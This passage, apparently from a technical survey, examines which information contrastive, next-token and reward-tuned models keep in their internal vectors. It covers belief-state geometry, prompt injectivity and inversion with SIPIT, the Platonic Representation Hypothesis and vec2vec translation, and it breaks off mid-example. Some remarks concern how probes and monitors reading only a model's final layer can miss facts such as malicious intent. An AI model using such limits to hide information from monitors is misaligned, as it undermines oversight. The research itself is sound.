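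*Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) measured how severe suppression can become. The researchers stacked a handwritten digit and an unrelated colour photograph as channels of one image. A linear classifier on vectors from SimCLR, a contrastive method, identified the digit with 99% accuracy and the photographed object with 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. With MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, accuracy was 98% for the digit and 77% for the object. Contrastive methods can therefore differ greatly in what they keep, depending on details of training.

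The same study tested OpenAI's CLIP on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that differ visibly but have similar CLIP vectors. CLIP scored 20.0% on average, ranging from 40.0% for colour and appearance to 6.7% for both quantity and relative position. Because the benchmark concentrates on pairs that CLIP confuses, these scores exaggerate its weakness on ordinary photographs. They do show which kinds of detail a widely used encoder can miss, such as whether a rabbit faces left or right.

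### Ways to keep suppressed features

Better-designed pairs can remove a shortcut. If the two halves of each pair have different random colours, the encoder cannot match them by colour and has to rely on shape or texture. But training then no longer rewards keeping colour, so this helps only when the developer knows which features will matter later.

Harder negatives have a similar drawback. If every candidate has the same colour as the input, colour cannot identify the match. Robinson and colleagues proved that every encoder with the lowest limiting loss then suppresses colour. In their experiments, making the task harder by lowering the temperature or choosing more similar negatives made shape and texture easier to decode from the representations, but colour harder.

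Implicit feature modification changes the encoded vectors instead of the inputs. It moves the match's vector slightly away from the input's vector and the negatives' vectors slightly towards it, which weakens whatever features currently separate the match from the negatives. Training then minimises the average of the loss before and after this change, so the encoder can benefit from both old and new features. The method reduced feature suppression and improved results on vision and medical-imaging tasks.

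Zhang and colleagues combined several encoders trained in stages. They grouped the first encoder's vectors into clusters and trained the next encoder with negatives from the same cluster as the input, so that the features behind the clusters no longer helped tell them apart. They then concatenated the vectors from all stages to keep what the earlier encoders had learned. On MMVP, this raised CLIP's average score from 20.0% to 32.6%, a large gain, though the combined encoder still failed most of the questions.

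Another option is to read an earlier layer. Li and colleagues describe contrastive methods as placing a small extra network g between the encoder f and the loss, so the loss acts on g(f(x)). Even if g(f(x)) suppresses a feature, f(x) can still contain it, because by the data-processing inequality f(x) has at least as much information about the input as g(f(x)). Robinson and colleagues also cite evidence that features from low and middle layers matter more than later ones when an encoder is transferred to a new task. The theory does not guarantee that an earlier layer holds a particular fact, so a developer still has to test for it.

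### Next-token prediction and belief states

The next-token loss at each position is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On average, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The last layer's vector at a position therefore only has to determine the distribution of one token. Vectors in earlier layers also supply information to attention at later positions.

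Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the difference with an endless sequence that repeats 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 01, the next is R. If they are 10, the reader cannot tell whether R came first or second. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began with 01, and has a 75% chance of being 1 if it began with 10. A network that treated the two beginnings as the same would predict the next digit just as well, but would predict the one after it less accurately.

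A network that carries all its memory forward in one state must therefore keep every distinction that changes the distribution of later text. Shai and colleagues describe this information as a belief state, the probabilities of the hidden states of the process that generates the text, given the tokens so far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a general definition. A quantity bₜ computed from the first t tokens is a belief state if

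E[f(future) | bₜ] = E[f(future) | x₁, …, xₜ]

for every bounded function f of the later tokens. In other words, bₜ is sufficient for the whole future.

This requirement has been proven for recurrent networks, which pass a single state from one token to the next. Transformers can also attend directly to earlier positions, so no single vector has to carry everything. Shai and colleagues proposed that an optimal transformer still holds the belief state somewhere across the layers at each position. They tested this on small artificial processes for which they could calculate the correct beliefs. For one process with three hidden states, these beliefs form a fractal in a triangle. A linear map from the final layer's 64-number vector closely reproduced the fractal.

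Another process produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented these states well, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them well. Distances between the mapped vectors followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they followed differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The final layer can drop distinctions that do not affect the next token, so a monitor that reads only this layer may miss information that earlier layers contain.

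Shai and colleagues also point to a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The objective can therefore require information without requiring a form that a linear probe can read. Ordinary training happened to produce linear belief states in these experiments.

### From artificial processes to natural-looking text

These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Later work examined how the beliefs arise and whether they appear in more complicated data. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that in small transformers trained on the fractal process, attention produces an intermediate pattern, which the MLP stretches and compresses into the final one. So layers of the same model can hold related information in different arrangements.

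In language, a belief state would have to cover many things, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers trained on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel, where each token combined one output from every process. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. When the processes were independent, the trained model's vectors varied in about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. Larger models with enough dimensions to track all the combinations behaved similarly.

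Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent given the tokens. Otherwise, it discards the correlations between them, which an optimal predictor needs. Even when the correlations mattered, the models began by tracking the processes separately and only gradually added dimensions to recover the missing information. The information a model "must keep" is therefore what it needs to reach the lowest possible loss, and a model with a higher loss can lack some of it.

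Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to real language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its internal vectors along one of eight unrelated directions from a feature dictionary. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text, without giving it any information about the directions.

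A linear map from the new model's vectors partly recovered the ideal belief about the active direction, with an R² of 0.49, and identified the correct direction 57.7% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer with full access to the text-writing model would reach 76.2%. A comparison model trained on text whose direction jumped at random among all eight scored 52%, with an R² of 0.41. Most of the readable information therefore came from recognising the direction in the text, and a smaller part from learning the order of the switches. The experiment shows that next-token training can preserve, though far from perfectly, a faint, unlabelled property that affects the text throughout.

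### Why early positions serve later ones

Gradient descent gives a transformer a direct reason to store information for later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this visible by treating the weights θ as if each position i had its own copy θᵢ. The gradient of the total loss is then

Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j. The terms with j greater than i change the computation at an early position in order to improve a later prediction.

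Wu and colleagues call storage that results from these terms "pre-caching". They use "breadcrumbs" for the alternative, in which information useful for the present token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms that link later losses to earlier positions. Later positions in these models could still read earlier vectors, but training did not adjust those vectors to help with later predictions.

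In an artificial task, each position received a number whose sine might be needed at one of the next ten positions. Ordinary transformers calculated and stored the sine in advance, even when the chance that any later position would use it was only about 10%. In that setting, the normalised loss was 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic one. Next-token training can therefore preserve information that is rarely useful, at least in a small model with a simple task.

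The difference was much smaller in real text. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the information GPT-2 passed forward was therefore a by-product of predicting the present token. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. Larger models appear to store more information that is useful only later, but the models tested were all smaller than current chat assistants.

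### What low prediction error guarantees

A model that predicts text well should be useful for other tasks, though more for some than for others. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) analyses a model that gives token v a probability proportional to exp(Eᵥ·Θ(X)), where Eᵥ is the token's embedding and Θ(X) is the final vector for the context X. The prediction error ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's.

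If ε is small and the embeddings satisfy a condition that prevents degenerate directions, two tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. This guarantee is much weaker for rare tokens. It includes an error term of √(ε/p), where p is the frequency of the rarer token, and the measure of difference between contexts never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is smaller than p. For a token that makes up one in 100,000 of the text, ε would have to be below 0.00001. Real embeddings of rare words may still be good, but low average loss does not prove it.

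Wang also bounds the error of a linear probe on the final vector. The bound falls as the probe gets more labelled examples and as ε shrinks, provided that tokens pointing to the same class occur in similar contexts. It also contains a term that depends on how well the labels agree with the tokens that could plausibly come next. In "traveled to Jordan", many other place names could replace "Jordan", so the preceding words already suggest the label "location". Better prediction does not reduce this term. If a property such as malicious intent has little effect on which token comes next, low prediction error does not guarantee that a linear probe on the final vector can find it, although an earlier layer may contain it.

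The loss also does not determine how the information is arranged. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Θ with AΘ and each Eᵥ with (A⁻¹)ᵀEᵥ leaves every prediction unchanged, even though this can stretch one direction and shrink another. A linear probe with unlimited data could adjust to the change, but distances between vectors would differ, and so could the results of any method that depends on those distances.

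### Reward tuning with a tie to the reference model

Reward tuning usually starts from a reference model, π_ref, and penalises the tuned model, π, for moving away from it. For a prompt x and possible answers y, training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β D[π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]

where the average is over answers from π, r is the reward, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant β sets the strength of the tie and has no connection with the β of the information bottleneck.

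The optimum follows from rearranging the terms. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β D[π(y|x) ‖ π*(y|x)]

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The best tuned model is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

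Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 33%, 54% and 13%. With β = 0.1, B receives 99.99%. Either way, A remains 2.5 times as likely as C because their rewards are equal. The tuned model needs the distinctions that the reference model used to set such ratios in order to reproduce them. Two prompts that led to different answers before tuning will still do so at the optimum unless the rewards exactly cancel the difference.

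The incentive to preserve these distinctions from the reference model depends on β, and it almost disappears when β is small. In the rearranged objective, a tuned model that departs from the optimum π* falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from π*. If the model made A and C equally likely while keeping their combined probability the same, the shortfall would be about 0.05 units of reward with β = 1 but only about a millionth of a unit with β = 0.1.

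A weak tie (small β) also magnifies the effect of errors in the estimated reward. Wang's bound on how often a tuned model produces implausible text contains the factor exp(2e/β), where e is the largest of these errors. If e is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 when β is 0.5 and 7.4 when β is 0.1.

These results describe the model's answers, and different internal vectors can produce the same answers, so how much tuning changes the vectors has to be measured.

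### Reward alone

When reward is the only training objective, the optimal policy is to choose an answer with the highest reward. The model therefore doesn't need to represent two inputs differently if they have the same best answer. For example, if the best reply to a request for malware and to a request for a weapon design is the same refusal, the model doesn't need to record which request it received.

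*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines two conditions for a representation to be sufficient for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward how to act in a series of situations, or states. A representation is π*-sufficient if any two states that it merges have the same optimal policy. It is Q*-sufficient if they also have the same value for every action, meaning the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting optimally. If waiting is the best action in two states but is worth 1 in one and 10 in the other, a π*-sufficient representation can merge them but a Q*-sufficient one cannot. The stricter condition matters because an agent may be unable to learn the optimal policy from a representation that is rich enough to express it.

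The paper compares three objectives for training an encoder before the agent learns from reward:

- Forward information measures how much the current representation and action reveal about the next representation.
- State-only information leaves out the action.
- Inverse information measures how much two successive representations reveal about the action between them.

Rakelly and colleagues proved that an encoder that maximises forward information is sufficient for every reward function, assuming complete data and perfect optimisation. Such an encoder can drop only unpredictable noise from the state. The other two objectives can fail even under these conditions. For each, they give a small example in which the encoder merges states that need different actions, and the agent earns half the possible reward.

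Experiments with a simple video game showed the same failures. The agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Its actions do not affect the fruit, so inverse information can be maximized without recording where the fruit is. The fruit's position was hard to recover from the resulting vectors, and agents using them learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state does not help predict its future state unless the action is known. When the encoder was trained with state-only information, a classifier trained to read the gripper's state from the vectors did about as well as guessing.

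The forward and state-only encoders both used contrastive training, and the important difference was whether the pairs included the action. The choice of pairs again determined whether the encoder kept a fact that the later task needed. Next-token prediction, like the forward objective, favours information that helps predict the future. This information is useful for many later tasks, but much of it is unnecessary for any one of them. The guarantee does not directly apply to language models, because the proof assumes that the encoder receives the complete state, and a language model receives only text.

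The table sets out these requirements for a model at its theoretical optimum.

| Objective | What it must keep | What it may drop | What the theory leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | Enough shared information to separate matches from other candidates | Whatever the pairs do not share, and shared features that matching does not need | Which shared features survive, and what earlier layers hold |
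| Next-token prediction | Across layers and positions, whatever changes the distribution of later text; in the final vector, whatever changes the next token | Details that do not affect any later text; in the final layer, those that do not affect the next token | Which layer holds a fact, whether a linear probe can read it, and what an imperfect model omits |
| Reward with a strong tie to the reference model | The distinctions behind the reference model's answers, and those that change the reward | Distinctions that affect neither | How the internal vectors change |
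| Reward alone | Distinctions that change the best action | Differences between inputs with the same best action | Whether training removes unneeded facts that were already present |

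## Two rival views: little is lost, and capable models converge

These requirements are minimums, and they may be a poor guide to what a network's vectors hold. On one view, the architecture may preserve nearly the whole input. On the other, training for many tasks may require so much information that capable models end up with similar representations.

### Different prompts, different vectors

Many parts of a transformer lose information when considered on their own. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so it gives almost the same output for a vector and for its double. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue that a model with dozens of such steps need not lose much of its input, because it receives only sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length, and only finitely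 many of these exist. A function that loses information in general can still give a different output for each input it actually receives, just as squaring loses a number's sign but gives different results for 1, 2 and 3.

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat assistants, are almost surely injective. In these models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Let r(s;θ) be the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. For any two different prompts s and s′,

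r(s;θ) ≠ r(s′;θ)

with probability 1 over the random starting weights, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights, h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖². The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. A transformer combines its weights through sums, products, exponentials, division by positive numbers and smooth activation functions. This makes h real-analytic, which means that it equals a power series near every point.
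2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, switching off every layer and giving those tokens different embeddings will do. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can carry the first differing token's information to the last position.
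3. Developers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, which has zero probability of hitting a set without volume. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
4. A training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. It could create collisions only by flattening a whole region of possible weights onto the collision set. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume at each point. This determinant is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all weights are zero, so it vanishes only on another set without volume. A step can therefore stretch or bend the cloud of possible weights but cannot flatten it, and the same holds for any finite series of steps.

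The result strengthens Goldfeld and colleagues' point about small deterministic networks, where the mutual information between input and vector stays constant through training. For a transformer that meets the theorem's conditions, the last vector determines the entire prompt.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last.

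For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, the researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again no two prompts had the same vector. The closest pairs they found by hand in Llama and Mistral were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", so the prompts could in principle have shared a final vector, but the closest two final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.2 apart. The vectors kept information about the earlier passage that the model did not need to predict the next word.

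These distances show that the vectors differ, but not that a probe could read a given fact from them. For example, two prompts about different crimes might have different vectors only because their punctuation differs.

### Recovering the prompt

If no two prompts share a vector, it should be possible to recover the text from the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm for this, SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V, it needs at most T × V attempts, and far fewer in practice because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

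SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position on average. The method tolerates errors in the vectors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores these vectors is in effect storing its users' text and should protect it accordingly.

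This recovery is weaker evidence for retention than it may appear, because each vector has to identify only one new token. SIPIT uses a separate vector for each token, and at each step it has already recovered all the earlier tokens. The theorem implies that the final vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but finding that prompt by trial would require searching every possible text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work, and earlier attempts by others to rebuild text from limited signals, such as next-token probabilities, gave only approximate results.

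### Where the theorem applies

The proof needs smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. All 18 recent model families that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth ones. A developer can still create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, including with small batches, for step sizes between 0 and 1. It does not cover adaptive methods such as Adam, which most developers use.

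Quantisation, which rounds weights to a few bits to save memory, is another exception because rounding is not smooth. Still, tests found no collisions in 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three models, or in 4-bit versions of two larger ones with 14 and 70 billion parameters.

The precision of the vectors sets a harder limit. The theorem assumes that each number in a vector has unlimited digits, but computers often store it in 16 bits. At this precision, a Llama-3.1-8B vector of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits. Each token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and the model accepts prompts many times longer than that. Nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish, and every text that people write might still get its own vector. But for long conversations, it is no longer mathematically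 certain that one stored vector holds everything.

The training objective plays almost no part in the proof, appearing only in the fourth step as the cross-entropy loss that is standard in next-token prediction. The target can be any probability distribution over tokens, and the training examples can come in any order. A model trained to predict random tokens would therefore satisfy the theorem, as does an untrained model. A basic reward-tuning step is a rescaled cross-entropy step on the model's own answer, so a similar proof should work for it, although the paper does not give one. It is still an open problem whether the result extends to transformers that process images, so the theorem does not cover the image half of CLIP.

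This generality is the main strength of the retention view, because it means that the architecture preserves information. But the theorem holds equally for random and trained networks, so it cannot show what training changes.

Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that training and depth change how the vectors are arranged. In GPT-2 Small, they followed 100 prompts, each with 1,000 possible next tokens, through all 12 layers. The average smallest distance between continuations grew from 1.9 to 4.6, while the number of dimensions the vectors effectively filled fell from about 21 to 16. Vectors can therefore become more compact by one measure without merging. On this account, the falling complexity that Conklin and colleagues measured during pretraining would reflect information being reorganised rather than lost.

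### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks arrange their representations in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even when they differ in objective, data and type of input. They think the representations converge towards a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and training on either should lead a model towards the same reality behind them.

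Two models may represent inputs with vectors that have different numbers of dimensions, so Huh and colleagues compare the similarities between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. In a model f, these similarities form a kernel, K(a,b) = f(a)·f(b) for every pair of inputs a and b. Their main measure is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other, the photograph's score is 0.3.

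Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 vision models with various designs and objectives. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. Language models that were better at predicting text also resembled vision models more, when the language models were given Wikipedia captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. But the score for these pairs reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

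### Why different objectives might lead to one representation

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can serve them all. Of the four encoders in the three-bit message example, three work for a task that needs only the subject. Two still work if a second task needs the tone, and only one if a third needs the urgency. Next-token prediction amounts to very many tasks, and Huh and colleagues argue that contrastive learning also combines many classification tasks. This argument shares the selection view's premise that targets determine what a model keeps, but its conclusion is that differences between objectives matter less as the number of tasks grows.

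Model size is another reason to expect convergence. If one best representation exists, a small model may be unable to compute it, and two small models may learn different approximations. Larger models can compute more functions, so two of them are more likely to both come close to the best one. This argument applies to models trained on different objectives only if those objectives have similar optima.

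The last reason is that regularisation and the training process tend to favour simple solutions, even though a large model could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias towards simplicity grows with model size.

The case for convergence depends heavily on the argument from simplicity, because two next-token models can make exactly the same predictions with different distances between inputs. Only a shared bias toward certain arrangements could make their kernels agree, and which arrangement is simplest is left unspecified.

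### Contrastive learning and pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues derive the common endpoint mathematically for one idealised case, in which the world is a sequence of discrete events. A camera always turns a given event into the same image, a writer always turns it into the same text, and no two events give the same image or text. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to classify each pair as coming from nearby moments or from unrelated ones. It scores each pair with the dot product of the vectors that represent the two observations.

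Up to a constant, the best score is the logarithm of the same ratio that determines the ideal InfoNCE score:

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a true pair consists of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each observation on its own, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. If rain and an umbrella each make up 10% of observations, pairs drawn from unrelated moments will match that pair 1% of the time. If pairs drawn from nearby moments match it 4% of the time, the PMI is log₂(4%/1%) = 2 bits.

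Each event has exactly one image and one text, so the images of rain and umbrella occur together as often as the texts about them. The vision model and the language model therefore learn the same PMI for every pair and, up to a constant, the same kernel. Two sets of vectors with the same kernel differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift. A single transformation of this kind would then convert every linear probe for one model into a probe for the other.

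As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues built vectors for colours from how often the colours occur together in small photographs, and compared them with vectors from language models. In both sets of vectors, the layout of the colours roughly matched how similar people perceive them to be.

The derivation depends on strong assumptions, including that different kinds of input carry the same information. Real captions leave out much of a picture, and a belief in free speech is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two models can agree only up to the information their inputs share. The score must also be able to equal the PMI of every pair, unlike the limited scores in the feature-suppression theorem of Robinson and colleagues. Finally, a learner trained on pairs of neighbouring moments and one trained on pairs of distorted copies of the same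 photograph estimate different probabilities, so the derivation does not imply that their kernels agree.

The largest gap for the question of objectives is that both learners in the derivation have the same one. The derivation shows how a model of images and a model of text could converge, but not that a contrastive encoder converges with a next-token model. For that, Huh and colleagues rely on the general arguments about tasks, size and simplicity, and on related work showing that predictive models also learn which things occur together. They exclude specialised systems from their claim, since these may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of the world.

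### What would count as convergence

Some critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different models share structure but finds it unclear what they are supposed to converge to, since a probability distribution over events is not a representation. This objection is stronger against the general statement than against the derivation, which names the PMI kernel as the endpoint. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores may reflect accidental correlations rather than a shared representation. It cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which recalibrated the original evidence, as a sign that this problem affects real measurements.

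The hypothesis must also limit how much two "similar" representations may differ. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence up to some transform. If any transform is allowed, the claim is trivially true for language models that satisfy the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. Each of these models gives every prompt its own vector, so some transform always maps one model's vectors to another's, even if neither model has been trained. Convergence becomes a substantial claim only when the transform has to be simple, such as a rotation, or when a researcher can find it with little information.

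### Translating between text encoders

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied on the second of these conditions to translate between the vectors of different text encoders without any text encoded by both. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two encoders, with the two sets computed from different texts. A small network for each encoder maps its vectors into a common space, and another maps them back out.

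During training, discriminator networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations to resemble real vectors as a group. Other losses penalize changes to a vector after a round trip to the other space, and changes in the distances between vectors. In an ablation on one pair of encoders, removing the distance loss, the round-trip loss or the discriminator in the common space cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

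Jha and colleagues tested each translation by comparing it with the second encoder's own vector for the same text. They report the cosine between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction, and top-1 accuracy, which is how often the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates. The table gives ranges over pairs of encoders, counting each direction of translation separately.

| Translation | Top-1 without translation | Cosine with vec2vec | Top-1 with vec2vec |
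|---|---|---|---|
| Between text encoders built on the same base model (6) | 99–100% | 0.78–0.92 | 99–100% |
| Between text encoders built on different base models (14) | 0% | 0.74–0.87 | 82–100% |
| From a text encoder to CLIP (5) | not applicable | 0.62–0.78 | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text encoder (5) | not applicable | 0.67–0.75 | 0–72% |

The second row is stronger evidence than the first, where the encoders matched almost perfectly before any translation. In the second row, the encoders' vectors look unrelated, but the relations between texts are similar enough to reveal which vector belongs to which text. Top-1 accuracy is more informative than the cosine. In one case, a comparison method reached the same cosine as vec2vec, 0.83, but got 0% of matches right, compared with 84% for vec2vec. The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar material, and top-1 accuracy on medical records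 ranged from 1% to 100%.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that a much simpler method can translate between text encoders. It groups each encoder's vectors into clusters, matches clusters across encoders by their distances to the other clusters, and fits a linear map that is close to a rotation. It reached 96–100% top-1 accuracy on the same 20 translations in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This supports convergence more strongly than the original result, because a near-rotation can do little to create a similarity that was not already there.

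Dar's method is also more dependable than vec2vec. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec from several starting points and kept the best result, because training was unstable. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, averaged over all their runs on text encoders and found that 41% of candidates were closer to a vec2vec translation than the correct match was, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.03% for Dar's method. Between separately trained vision and language models, Schnaus and colleagues' new method recovered only a coarse correspondence, with 15% of candidates closer than the correct match.

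We can learn little from this evidence about differences in objective. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and type of input. Most of the text encoders they tested learned contrastively from matched texts, and another, Stella, learned to imitate existing encoders. The base models of all these encoders had also learned to fill in missing words. Translation was much worse to and from CLIP, whose training task differed most from the others. CLIP also learned contrastively, but from pictures paired with captions. Its training text and vector length differ too, so the choice of pairs may not be the only cause.

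### Predictions for a change of objective

Suppose a linear probe can detect urgent messages from a next-token model's vectors, and a developer wants to know whether this will also work with a contrastive encoder.

If the objective selects what is kept, whether the finding carries over depends on the encoder's matched pairs. Where urgency varied at random within pairs, training did not reward the encoder for recording it, so even a new probe trained on many labelled examples should do little better than guessing. The finding should carry over for facts that both objectives require, such as the subject of the message.

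If almost nothing is lost, the contrastive encoder still holds the urgency of each message, but possibly in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The developer will probably need to train a new probe, and its accuracy should improve with more labelled examples or a more flexible probe. Negative findings should be the least likely to carry over to another encoder, since they may reflect only the limits of one probe.

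If capable models converge, the developer may not need new labels. A simple map between the two models' representation spaces, fitted on ordinary messages, should let the old probe work on the new model with most of its accuracy. This should work better for larger and more general models and may fail for an encoder built for one narrow purpose.

The two views could also each be right about different facts. Subject might determine the large distances between vectors in both models, while urgency remains in the contrastive encoder only as a small difference along one direction. The old probe for subject would then work after a simple map, the old probe for urgency would fail, and a new probe for urgency would need very many labelled examples to succeed.

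## Is unneeded information removed or only harder to read?

If a linear probe cannot recover a message's urgency from a contrastive encoder's representation, the encoder may have discarded that information, or the probe may be too weak to find it. Mutual information does not measure how much a given probe can read, because it includes everything an ideal reader could recover.

### Information for a limited reader

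*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could break the code, but they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them.

Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader to a family V of prediction methods, such as all linear classifiers. Each method f in the family takes a representation z and gives a probability f[z](y) to every possible value y of the target. The uncertainty that remains for the best method in the family is

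H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[z](y)]

where the infimum, the lowest value that can be reached or approached, is over all f in V. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for a reader that sees no representation. Readable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

This difference is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include functions that ignore the representation. If V contains every possible function, readable information equals mutual information. In the earlier example of two coin flips recorded as +1 or −1, the vector holds 1 bit about whether the coins match. The readable information is 0 bits for linear classifiers and 1 bit for networks with a hidden layer.

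Processing data can increase the amount of readable information it contains, even though the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in mutual information. For example, decrypting a message about someone's plans adds nothing to its mutual information with those plans, but it lets an ordinary reader learn much more about them. A network's later layers can likewise make information easier to read, while training could make a fact harder to read without removing it.

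Readable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently simple family of probes, the error in estimating it from N labelled examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A more flexible family can extract more information but needs more examples to avoid overfitting. A probe's result therefore depends on both the vector and the probe.

### A faint bit

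Suppose an encoder records urgency on one coordinate, as +0.01 for urgent messages and −0.01 for the rest, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 then shifts the value. The best guess is the sign of the result. It is correct with probability

Φ(0.01/0.05) = Φ(0.2) = 57.9%

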